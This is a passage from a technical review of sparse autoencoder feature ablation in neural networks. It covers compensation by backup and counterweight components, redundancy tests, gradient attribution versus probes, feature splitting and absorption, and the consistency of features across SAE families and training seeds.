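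The researchers then measured the contribution E of later directions to the verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right verdict disappeared. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution at dose 0, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes as the core's signal gets stronger. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which supports the verdict less, or opposes it more, when the core's signal is strong.

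Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and checked them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component that stayed idle until the core failed would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a second component, the counterweight, subtracts 2 in response. When a researcher removes the first component, the counterweight stops subtracting anything. The table compares this with a backup that becomes active only after the removal.

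| Situation | Component | Other part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, normal run | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Counterweight, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, normal run | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Backup, component removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a component adds 5 to a score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 3. This could happen because a counterweight subtracts 2 while the component is active, or because a backup adds 2 once the component is removed. With the counterweight, 3 is the component's true net effect in the unmodified model. With the backup, the component's effect in the unmodified model is the full 5, and the ablation understates it. A partial ablation could help distinguish the two. If the researcher halves the component's contribution to 2.5, a proportional counterweight subtracts 1 and the score becomes 1.5. A backup that responds only to complete removal adds nothing,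 so the score becomes 2.5.

The evidence for a proportional response is good on this task, but the word "counterweight" can mislead. The label depends only on the slope, so a component that helps the right answer in a normal run can qualify if it helps more when the core is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads that their intervention could affect, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They take this to mean that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a response that was active all along. Under both accounts, a small total effect can hide a large direct contribution, but the accounts differ on whether the unmodified model already cancels part of that contribution.

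The true-or-false experiments measured the model's verdict at a single token, and the researchers chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. Besides the GPT-2 heads, the researchers studied neurons and singular directions, which come from a decomposition of the model's weight matrices, but no SAE features. Extending the result to SAE features is a reasonable inference, because a feature also writes a fixed direction at varying strength into a stream that later components read.

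### Tests that could not have found an effect

A null result may also come from an experiment that had little chance of detecting the feature's role.

The SAE may have divided one concept among several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an SAE may learn several versions of a colour feature, each active only when some unrelated condition also holds, such as gendered language or a certain position in the text. In standard ReLU SAEs, about 26% of the ten most dominant features belonged to redundant pairs. If two versions are active on the same token, they may form an OR gate. If they are active on different texts, removing one affects only the texts where it is active, and the average effect over a mixed test set may be close to zero.

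Removing a feature may seem to change nothing because the measurement is too coarse. Suppose a model has two possible answers and removing a feature reduces the logit gap between them by 2. If the gap falls from 6 to 4, the probability of the right answer falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%. The effect on the logits is the same, but accuracy changes only in the second case. In a real example, removing one of Munigety's name features lowered the gap, but even removing fifteen rarely changed the answer.

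For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit gap over accuracy or probability for finding partial effects. But a feature that makes the model expect a name might raise the logits of "Mary" and "Tom" equally, so removing it would leave the gap unchanged. They therefore recommend looking at several metrics. The KL divergence between the full output distributions would reveal a general shift towards or away from names.

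The edit may miss the tokens where the feature acts, as with the last-token ablations described earlier. In image models, it may miss the relevant locations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing a feature only where it was most active had almost no effect on the classifier, while suppressing it everywhere had a larger effect. Neither edit changed any predictions, so a study that counted only changed predictions would have found no effect in either case.

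Ablating a feature changes nothing if the test inputs never activate it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows a less obvious case in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. Such a network can store two features in opposite directions, w and −w. An SAE feature with direction w stays at zero when only the −w feature is present, because its activation can't be negative, so ablating it on those inputs has no effect. A comparison of directions that ignores sign would still match the SAE feature to both stored features.

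Some matched SAE features had exactly zero effect when ablated, yet steering along the same direction with the right sign changed the intended output. In a well-trained SAE, ablation had no effect for 2 of the 22 matched features. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found 1 such feature among 7 matches, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is. A researcher can rule out this problem by checking that the feature is active on the test inputs before ablating it.

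### Removing several features together

To test for redundancy, a researcher can remove the suspected substitutes together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. If the components act as an OR gate, the joint effect is larger than the sum. Gong and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

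A joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects also suggests some overlap, but single ablations can still detect features that overlap in this way. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports results for 20 pairs of SAE features in a model of gene activity in single cells. The features in each pair came from the same biological pathway, and the researchers measured how ablating them changed features in a later layer. The median redundancy ratio was 0.74, so the joint effect was typically smaller than the sum, and no pair had a joint effect above its sum. The paper calls this redundancy, but it resembles the AND gate more than the OR gate, since single ablations already have large effects compared with the joint one.

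The number of possible combinations limits this test. If 300 features are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Removing features one after another, and keeping out any whose removal seems harmless, takes fewer tests, but the result can depend on the order. In the OR gate, whichever of A and B is removed first has no effect, and the other then appears essential.

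A large effect from removing features together also supports a claim only about the group. Accuracy fell when Hoang and colleagues removed sets of features, but this did not show that each feature in the set was necessary. A joint test also needs control sets of the same size, just as removing several directions does.

Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper search, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher first removes a chosen set S and then tests every other component u:

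score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

In the OR gate, let S contain only A. Removing B has no effect while A is present but has an effect of 1 once A is gone, so B's score is 1. An irrelevant feature scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no method that relies only on these measurements can always tell the two apart.

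In GPT-2 small, the score separated the eight known backup heads from all other candidates with a result of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the unmodified model reached 0.67. Removing other groups of three heads instead, chosen to do similar damage, lowered the score's result to 0.40, so the backups' scores depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was performing.

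This method needs far fewer runs than a search over all pairs, but the researcher has to know what to put in S. It may also miss a backup made up of a hundred features that each become only slightly more important. On other tasks, the score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. All these tests used attention heads, so it is unknown how well the method finds backup SAE features.

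### Holding the backup fixed

A researcher can also remove a component while keeping its suspected backup at the value it had in the normal run. After removing the three main heads, Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads at their values from the normal run, and the logit gap fell by a further 0.57.

In the earlier table, removing the component while holding the other part fixed lowers the score by 5 in both situations, from 3 to −2 with the counterweight at −2 and from 5 to 0 with the backup at 0. The test therefore recovers the component's direct contribution, but it doesn't show whether the compensation was already active in the unmodified model.

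Holding all later components fixed measures only the direct effect. This test is too strict for many features, because they normally work by supplying information to later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A small direct effect is therefore no better evidence that a feature is inert than a small total effect, and researchers should report both. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. A researcher who suspects normalization is the cause can test this by holding the normalization factor at its original value.

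Neither measurement detects an OR gate whose two features are already active, because the second feature keeps the later unit firing without any change in its own value. Holding values fixed can also create combinations that the model would never produce, such as a counterweight that still subtracts 2 after what it offsets has been removed.

A feature may not have a single effect size. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions with the states of other components. In the GPT-2 name task, patching missed some components that mattered only under certain conditions and overstated the importance of others. Changing the estimator or the unit of analysis did not reliably solve the problem, because each change failed in its own predictable ways. Researchers should therefore report what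 they removed, held fixed and allowed to respond.

### Adding the feature instead

Mueller suggests adding a feature where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue for restoring a component's normal activation in a run on an altered prompt. In the OR gate, a run with neither feature gives the unit an input of 0, and adding either one raises the input to 1.5 and makes the unit fire. Adding features one at a time therefore reveals the effect of each without a search over pairs.

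This test fails for an AND gate, where adding one feature does nothing if the other is missing. It is also a test of sufficiency, and the added feature may act through a dormant route. A more natural alternative is to find inputs on which the model activates A but not B, and remove A there. If A and B always occur together, no such input exists.

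## Why features that track a behaviour often do not drive it

A null result can have a simpler explanation than a backup or a weak test. The feature may be active whenever the behaviour occurs but have little influence on it. Researchers often encounter such features because of how they choose what to ablate. They usually compare activations on two kinds of input, such as questions that a model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong, and ablate the features with the largest differences. Ablation then measures how much the output depends on what each feature adds, which can be very little even when the feature's activation differs greatly between the two kinds of input.

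### Two rankings of the same features

The effect of a small edit depends on the size of the edit and on how sensitive the output is to it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on wrong answers | 6 | 3 |
| Activation on right answers | 1 | 3 |
| Change in output per unit of activation | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Change when removed, on wrong answers | 0.06 | 1.5 |

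Ranking the features by difference puts A first and B last, but removing B has 25 times the effect of removing A because the output barely responds to A.

Ranking real features by statistical score or activation strength can also fail to identify those that most affect behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by their top statistical scores gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, ablating the most strongly active SAE features did about as much damage as ablating random ones.

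How often a feature is active also doesn't reliably predict whether it affects the output. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), rarely active features were more likely to affect the output in three types of SAE, but less likely in TopK SAEs.

### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues combine the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output in a quantity they call intervention attribution. Let Δ(h) be the change an intervention makes to the activation vector h, and let F(h) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast F rises as each entry of h increases. The attribution is

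α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

Zero ablation subtracts zd at each token, where z is the feature's activation and d is its direction. If a feature is active on only one token, with z = 4, and F rises by 0.1 per unit along d, removing the feature should lower F by about 0.4. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature at once.

The attribution is only an estimate, because a gradient measures only the slope at the starting point. In steering tests, it had the right sign for nearly all features when the step matched the feature's highest observed activation, but it failed for most of them at five times that step. The attribution can also be close to zero for a feature whose complete removal would change the output, if the output has levelled off at the feature's current activation.

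### What observational scores leave open

A correlation, a rank test or a difference in means uses only activations and outputs from natural prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that no such score can, in general, determine the attribution when the average edit moves h in a direction where natural activations don't vary.

Suppose the second coordinate of h is zero on every prompt. The functions F = h₁ and F = h₁ + 5h₂ then give identical outputs, so every observational score is the same for both. But an edit that raises h₂ by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5. If the coefficient were −5, the same edit would lower the output by 5. The observational data therefore don't determine the size or direction of the edit's effect.

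The experiments compared prompts within groups of at most eleven, so the differences between prompts covered at most ten directions in a residual stream with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside those directions. Larger samples would cover more, so this figure is weak evidence about a study with thousands of prompts. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a correlation happens to predict an effect well in practice. A researcher with the model's weights doesn't need to rely on that, because the gradient supplies the missing information.

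### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

To compare a correlation with an attribution, Guo and colleagues first turn it into a prediction. They project the last token's activation vector onto d and fit a straight line that relates this score to the output. Multiplying the slope by the average edit gives the change that the probe predicts. They then prove that

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

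The Stein residual arises when the output F is a curved function of h. For example, if F = h³ and h is either −1 or 1, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at each point is 3.

The omitted-variable term arises when the edit leaves out something that normally changes with the feature. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but editing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The same term covers edits to tokens that the probe doesn't read.

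The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive. Suppose h is 0 or 2 equally often, F = h²/4, and the edit sets h to zero. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is ½, so the probe, which multiplies these averages, gives −½. Attribution multiplies the edit and gradient on each prompt before averaging, which gives −1. The actual effect is −½, because F falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts. Here the probe is correct and the attribution is twice the actual effect, so a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show which is more accurate.

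### How large the gap is in language models

On real models, the attribution did much better. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked features with FDFI, an importance measure that accounts for dependence between features. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

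The feature ranked 23rd had been lowering the probability of the right answer, but its rank did not show this. However, Guo and colleagues chose this example as an illustration after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required the attribution method to do better. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the same feature raised the right answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

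The overall results are stronger evidence. The gradient predicted the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations mentioned earlier, and the probe for only 17–35%. The probe scored below chance because a prediction of zero counts as a disagreement, and the probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for any feature that is inactive there. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

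Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features by different rules and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task. Part of this advantage may arise because attribution favours features that push the output the same way, while a set chosen by correlation can contain features whose effects cancel. The attribution sets had larger average effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average advantage was not statistically clear.

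### Features behind a probe and features behind an answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* tests the same distinction with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model whether factual statements were true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and then by how sensitive the logit gap between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

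They then ablated three kinds of feature set. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random sets changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's reading, shifting it by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap in changed answers was narrower, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features.

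The shared features did not control honesty in any simple sense. In one test, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect.

Probes can find influential features when the ranking also accounts for how strongly each feature is active. The most effective set of 16 features was chosen this way and changed 17.6% of answers, while removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1%. Sets chosen only by alignment with the probe changed 6.1%, and sets chosen only by sensitivity did no better, at 5.4%. An ablation's effect depends on both activation and sensitivity, so a ranking that leaves out activation can fail even if it uses the model's own gradients. The study covers one model, one layer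 and one main task.

### A toy model in which the features are known

In a language model, nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to say whether an SAE has found one. Bal avoided this problem with the toy network described earlier, which represents 22 of its 32 known features well. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction, gave the network inputs containing only the known feature, and ablated the match. The result is the ablation specificity:

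specificity = drop in the known feature's output ÷ average change in the other outputs

If the intended output falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation changes the intended output about as much as it changes the others on average.

The median specificity was 169 in a well-trained SAE and zero in a deliberately degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) failed because they were never active when the known feature was present. TopK usually selected other features instead. Only one of the 17 had passed a standard similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes them all as having passed. When Bal retrained the SAEs in a more reproducible setup, 18 matches in the degraded SAE passed the similarity test, and 3 of those (17%) failed the causal test. The 17% is a better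 guide to how often a close match in direction misleads, even in a poor SAE.

These failures differ from those in the truth-probe study because a feature that is never active doesn't track anything. The audit is therefore evidence against selecting features by direction, but not against selecting them by activation.

A specificity of zero doesn't show whether the feature was active at all, so Bal reports activity separately. A tiny effect can also have high specificity if the other outputs hardly move. The toy network has one output for each known feature, but a language model doesn't, so for GPT-2 small Bal used the logits of words related to each concept. The median specificity there was only 1.63 over seven features. The toy results come from 22 features, tested one at a time, in a single training run of each SAE, so they can't show how often features in a real model track a behaviour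 without driving it.

### Input features and output features

A feature's place in the network is another reason it can track a behaviour without driving it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which mainly affect the tokens it produces. To compute a feature's input score, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most promotes when multiplied by the output weights, then take the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

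For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. If the best-ranked token from the list then has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the normal run.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

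A feature in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, and moderate steering with it had no recognizable effect. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Someone who picked features by the text that activates them would choose the first and might miss the second.

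But a feature with a low output score can still affect the model's output. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" feature more strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature had this effect through later layers, not by promoting the words on its list. An ablation could therefore reveal a role that the output score doesn't measure, but the study did not ablate any features.

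"SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" reports that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. That figure compares the paper's results with scores published by other researchers. In the paper's own replication without the filter, steering scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Adding the filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

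The division between early and late layers also depends on the model, so a researcher can't classify a feature just from its layer. Using weights alone, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* finds a clear division in Llama-3.1-8B. Features tied to recognizable input tokens are common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third, while features that promote a coherent group of output tokens rise from near zero to over half at the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, both kinds are most common at the two ends of the network.

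### Features that correlate with errors

If a feature is more active when a model is about to answer wrongly, but removing it changes nothing, that does not by itself show that the feature is a special kind of passive error signal, which the model computes but doesn't act on. Several studies have found signals of error or falsehood that are easy to detect but hard to use to improve the model's answers. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probe directions could detect hallucinations, but steering along them corrected 0% of them, in models of several designs and sizes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect errors planted in a model's working. Removing the wrong value cut the share of cases that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. That experiment did not edit activations, so it is weaker evidence about what the probed direction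 does.

A feature could easily track a model's errors without causing them. Suppose a model answers 80% of biology questions correctly but only 40% of law questions, and the test has equal numbers of each. A legal vocabulary feature that is active on every law question and no biology question would then be active on 75% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones, so it would rank high in a search for error features. Removing it would not give the model the legal knowledge it lacks, so accuracy might well stay the same. Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). The sparsity penalty favours a simple cue that regularly accompanies a complex behaviour, because an SAE can represent the cue with a small penalty and leave out the rest.

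An error signal may also have a causal role even when removing it has no effect. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that ablating the activations at one token position outside the answer had no detectable effect on a model's ability to detect its errors. Yet inserting the normal activations at that position into a disrupted run restored the ability. Ablating both this position and the answer's last token in the middle layers impaired error detection more than ablating the last token alone, which suggests the redundancy described earlier.

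Correlation with a behaviour does not guarantee that a feature affects it, but features chosen by correlation sometimes have large effects. Hoang and colleagues removed sets of features that they had linked to learning from examples in the prompt, and accuracy fell by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of SAE. Accuracy fell less when they removed other sets of similar frequency and strength.

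Patel and colleagues report that most of the features they call inert correlate reliably with errors but have no effect when removed. This doesn't by itself show that error features are special. A researcher would also need to find that they lack effects more often than features of similar frequency and strength that have no link to errors. If most features of that frequency and strength do nothing when removed, then correlating with errors and having no effect would be a common combination.

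## Whether the result belongs to the model or to the autoencoder

A feature comes from one training run of one SAE, and another SAE for the same layer may divide the same activation vectors differently. Labels such as "inert" and "essential" nevertheless treat a feature as part of the model. A change in the output after subtracting zd is real even if the SAE is poor, but it takes more evidence to show that the model itself contains a unit that does what the feature does.

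### Feature splitting

A small SAE may have one feature for a broad concept where a larger SAE has several features for its subtypes. Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for French, and removing it lowers the logits of French words by 2 on every French text. A larger SAE instead has ten features, for French news, French fiction, French recipes and so on, each active on a tenth of the texts. Removing the news feature lowers the logits by 2 on news but changes nothing on the other texts, so its average effect across all French texts is 0.2. A researcher who ignores average effects below 0.5 would call the small SAE's feature important and all ten of the larger SAE's features inert, although the language model is the same.

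The narrower features can also be active together, each with part of the original strength. In that case, only removing them all at once shows how much the whole concept matters.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* shows how much such counts depend on an SAE's size. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the largest SAE had 64 times as many features as the smallest. The number of features active above a minimal rate grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The share of active features above the threshold fell from about 2% to 0.6%. Splitting would produce such a fall, because each resulting feature is active on fewer prompts, which lowers its estimated effect when averaged over all prompts.

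At 65,536 features the count even fell. The researchers attribute this to splitting, but they had not saved the decoder directions needed to check. Their estimates also come from gradients and correlated at only 0.36 with the effects of zero ablation, so the exact ratios may not hold for ablation.

### Feature absorption

In absorption, a specific feature encodes what a general feature would otherwise encode on some tokens. The earlier "snake" feature, for example, also encoded that the word begins with S. Let the first coordinate of the activation vector measure how strongly the model represents "begins with S", and the second how strongly it represents "snake". The vector is (2, 0) on "stone" and (2, 3) on "snake".

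An SAE can reconstruct the vector for "snake" perfectly in two ways. It can have a feature for each coordinate, with activations of 2 and 3 on "snake", which add up to 5. Or it can give the snake feature the direction (2, 3)/√13, which reproduces the whole vector with a single activation of √13, or about 3.6. The second way has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours a "begins with S" feature that does not activate on "snake".

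| Feature removed | Vector on "stone" | Vector on "snake" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| "Begins with S" | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| "Snake" | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Suppose a later layer uses the first coordinate to spell words. If the researcher tests spelling on "snake", removing the "begins with S" feature has no effect, even though the model uses that information, while removing the "snake" feature damages spelling. The reconstruction error is zero, so none of the tests for information left in the error would reveal the problem.

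A researcher can look for absorption by listing tokens that clearly have the property in the feature's label and checking whether the feature is active on them. If it is inactive on some of them, another active feature with a similar decoder direction may have absorbed the property. In this example, the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions is 0.55.

### The same word in different SAE families

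*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares features that are easy to match across SAEs because each is active on a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its close variants. The study surveys 3.9 million features from six models. It groups the SAEs into three families by training method: GemmaScope, LlamaScope and a community collection of BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK rule across a batch of tokens. The GemmaScope family also includes an older set of SAEs for GPT-2 small.

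The ablations cover far fewer features, at most 328 per layer. The researchers chose features whose decoder directions lay close to the embedding of one token, the vector that represents that token at the start of the residual stream. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit. They also removed comparison features from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layer tests. Of the 30 exceptions, 17 came from GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B.

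The paper calls this result necessity, but the result shows only that the logit fell, by a median of 0.0024 for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B. If the other logits stayed the same, a fall of that size would multiply the token's odds by about 0.998. These features are also active on the word itself, while a logit scores the next token, so the measurement seems to concern whether the model would repeat the word rather than whether it needs the feature to process the word.

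Part of the effect may come only from where the directions point. A further test compared the single-token features with the other features whose directions were closest to the same token's embedding. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the single-token features lowered the logit by an average of 1.9, and the comparison features by 1.3. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested this way.

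The families also differed on recovery, which is measured with the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final output map to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and ranks all tokens by the result. A feature counts as recovered if its token's average rank after the ablation is at most twice what it was before, with an allowance for ranks near the top. For example, an average rank of 40 may fall to 80.

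Recovery occurred for 96–98% of features under LlamaScope and for 62–71% under GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. The paper interprets high recovery as redundancy, with other features making up for the missing one. But "recovery" is misleading, since it is measured at the same layer as the edit, before any later layer could compensate. Recovery here means that the token's rank did not depend much on the removed feature. Other features may have supported the token as well, or the removed feature may have contributed little to its rank. The unrelated comparison features "recovered" at least 99.96% of the time, so high recovery alone can't distinguish a redundant feature from an irrelevant one.

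The cause of the difference is unsettled because the SAE family and the language model changed together. The study tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models. Results also varied widely within each SAE family. GemmaScope reached 91% recovery on Gemma-3-1B. Under LlamaScope, the median fall in the logit was 0.37 in Llama and 0.003 in the DeepSeek model.

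Comparisons within one model are more informative. On two Gemma models, the researchers matched 627 pairs of BatchTopK and GemmaScope features for the same word. Removing the BatchTopK feature shifted the word's rank by 278 places on average, against 196 for GemmaScope, which uses JumpReLU. But when the researchers compared TopK and JumpReLU encoders of equal size at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU had the larger effect, at 311 places against 200. The type of encoder therefore can't explain both results by itself. Making features compete for a limited number of active slots might explain why BatchTopK features had more influence, but TopK does this too and had the smaller effect. The researchers name the training recipe as the remaining candidate, which is reasonable for the comparisons within Gemma, but the contrast with LlamaScope could also come from differences between the language models.

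Changing a single training setting of the SAE can change the result. With TopK SAEs at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 when the SAE allowed 25 active features per token, and by 0.036 when it allowed 100. Results for individual words also differ between SAEs. At layer 22, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with a GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE. A claim about how much Gemma-2-2B relies on its "al" feature therefore needs to name the SAE.

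### The same feature from another seed

SAEs trained with the same data, size and recipe still learn partly different features if their seeds differ. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Li tested whether removing a feature from an image encoder has the same effect as removing its counterpart learned by an SAE with another seed.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, two with DINOv2 and one with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. In each setting, Li sampled 128 features per SAE and matched each with one feature in every other SAE, which gave 2,560 pairs. The matching was one-to-one and made the decoder directions as similar as possible overall. Li then removed the two features of a pair in separate runs on the same 500 images. If δ is the change in the encoder's output from removing the first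 feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over all images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect. If the second removal pushes the output in the same direction but only half as far, the error is 0.5² = 0.25 and the pair just passes. If the two effects have equal size, they can differ in direction by about 29 degrees. A match with no effect at all has an error of 1.

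The share of pairs that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. Choosing a bound other than 0.25 would not have changed the order of these settings. The shares would have ranged from 7.5% to 61% with a bound of 0.1, and from 16% to 75% with a bound of 0.5.

Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When Li matched features with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In a control with SAEs trained on random vectors that had the same covariance as real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. The passes among matched pairs are therefore very unlikely to be accidents of the test.

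Similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching decoder and encoder directions failed. Two features can write in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, so Li also compared what they add at the edited layer. The error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. If the directions and sizes are identical but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the pair fails. Using this error with the same bound of 0.25, Li predicted the outcome at the encoder's output wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A researcher could therefore screen features for agreement between seeds without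 running the later layers, at least in encoders like these.

The pass rate also depended on the size of the SAE. In the setting Li used to develop the test, layer 11 of DINOv2, it was 41% for SAEs with 6,144 features and 70% for SAEs with half as many. Larger SAEs may contain a higher share of features that depend on the training run, though this is a single comparison. All of Li's results come from image encoders, so the percentages are a poor guide to language models.

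### SAEs with random parts

If a successful edit proved that an SAE had found the model's own features, edits made with a random-feature SAE should fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three baselines. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder weights. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or more.

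The editing test uses statements such as "Paris is in France". The researchers encoded "Paris", replaced some of its feature activations with those of "Tokyo", and ran the model on the decoded result. A good edit changes the country to Japan but leaves other facts about Paris alone, such as the language spoken there. The score averages success at both. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 and soft-frozen ones 0.73. The SAEs with fixed decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the one with a fixed encoder 0.63.

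The soft-frozen SAEs still had considerable room to learn, so their result is less damaging than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to raise its cosine similarity with some useful direction from about 0 to 0.6. The fully fixed SAEs are the cleaner test of randomness, and they did clearly worse, though still surprisingly well.

The experiment also swapped activations rather than ablating features. The researchers trained a mask to choose which activations to swap from a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, so even a random dictionary offered many combinations that might work. Removing one feature chosen in advance leaves much less room for such a search to succeed by chance. Still, it is fairly safe to infer that, for ablation too, an edit with the desired effect is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own units, especially if the researcher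 selected the features for their effects.

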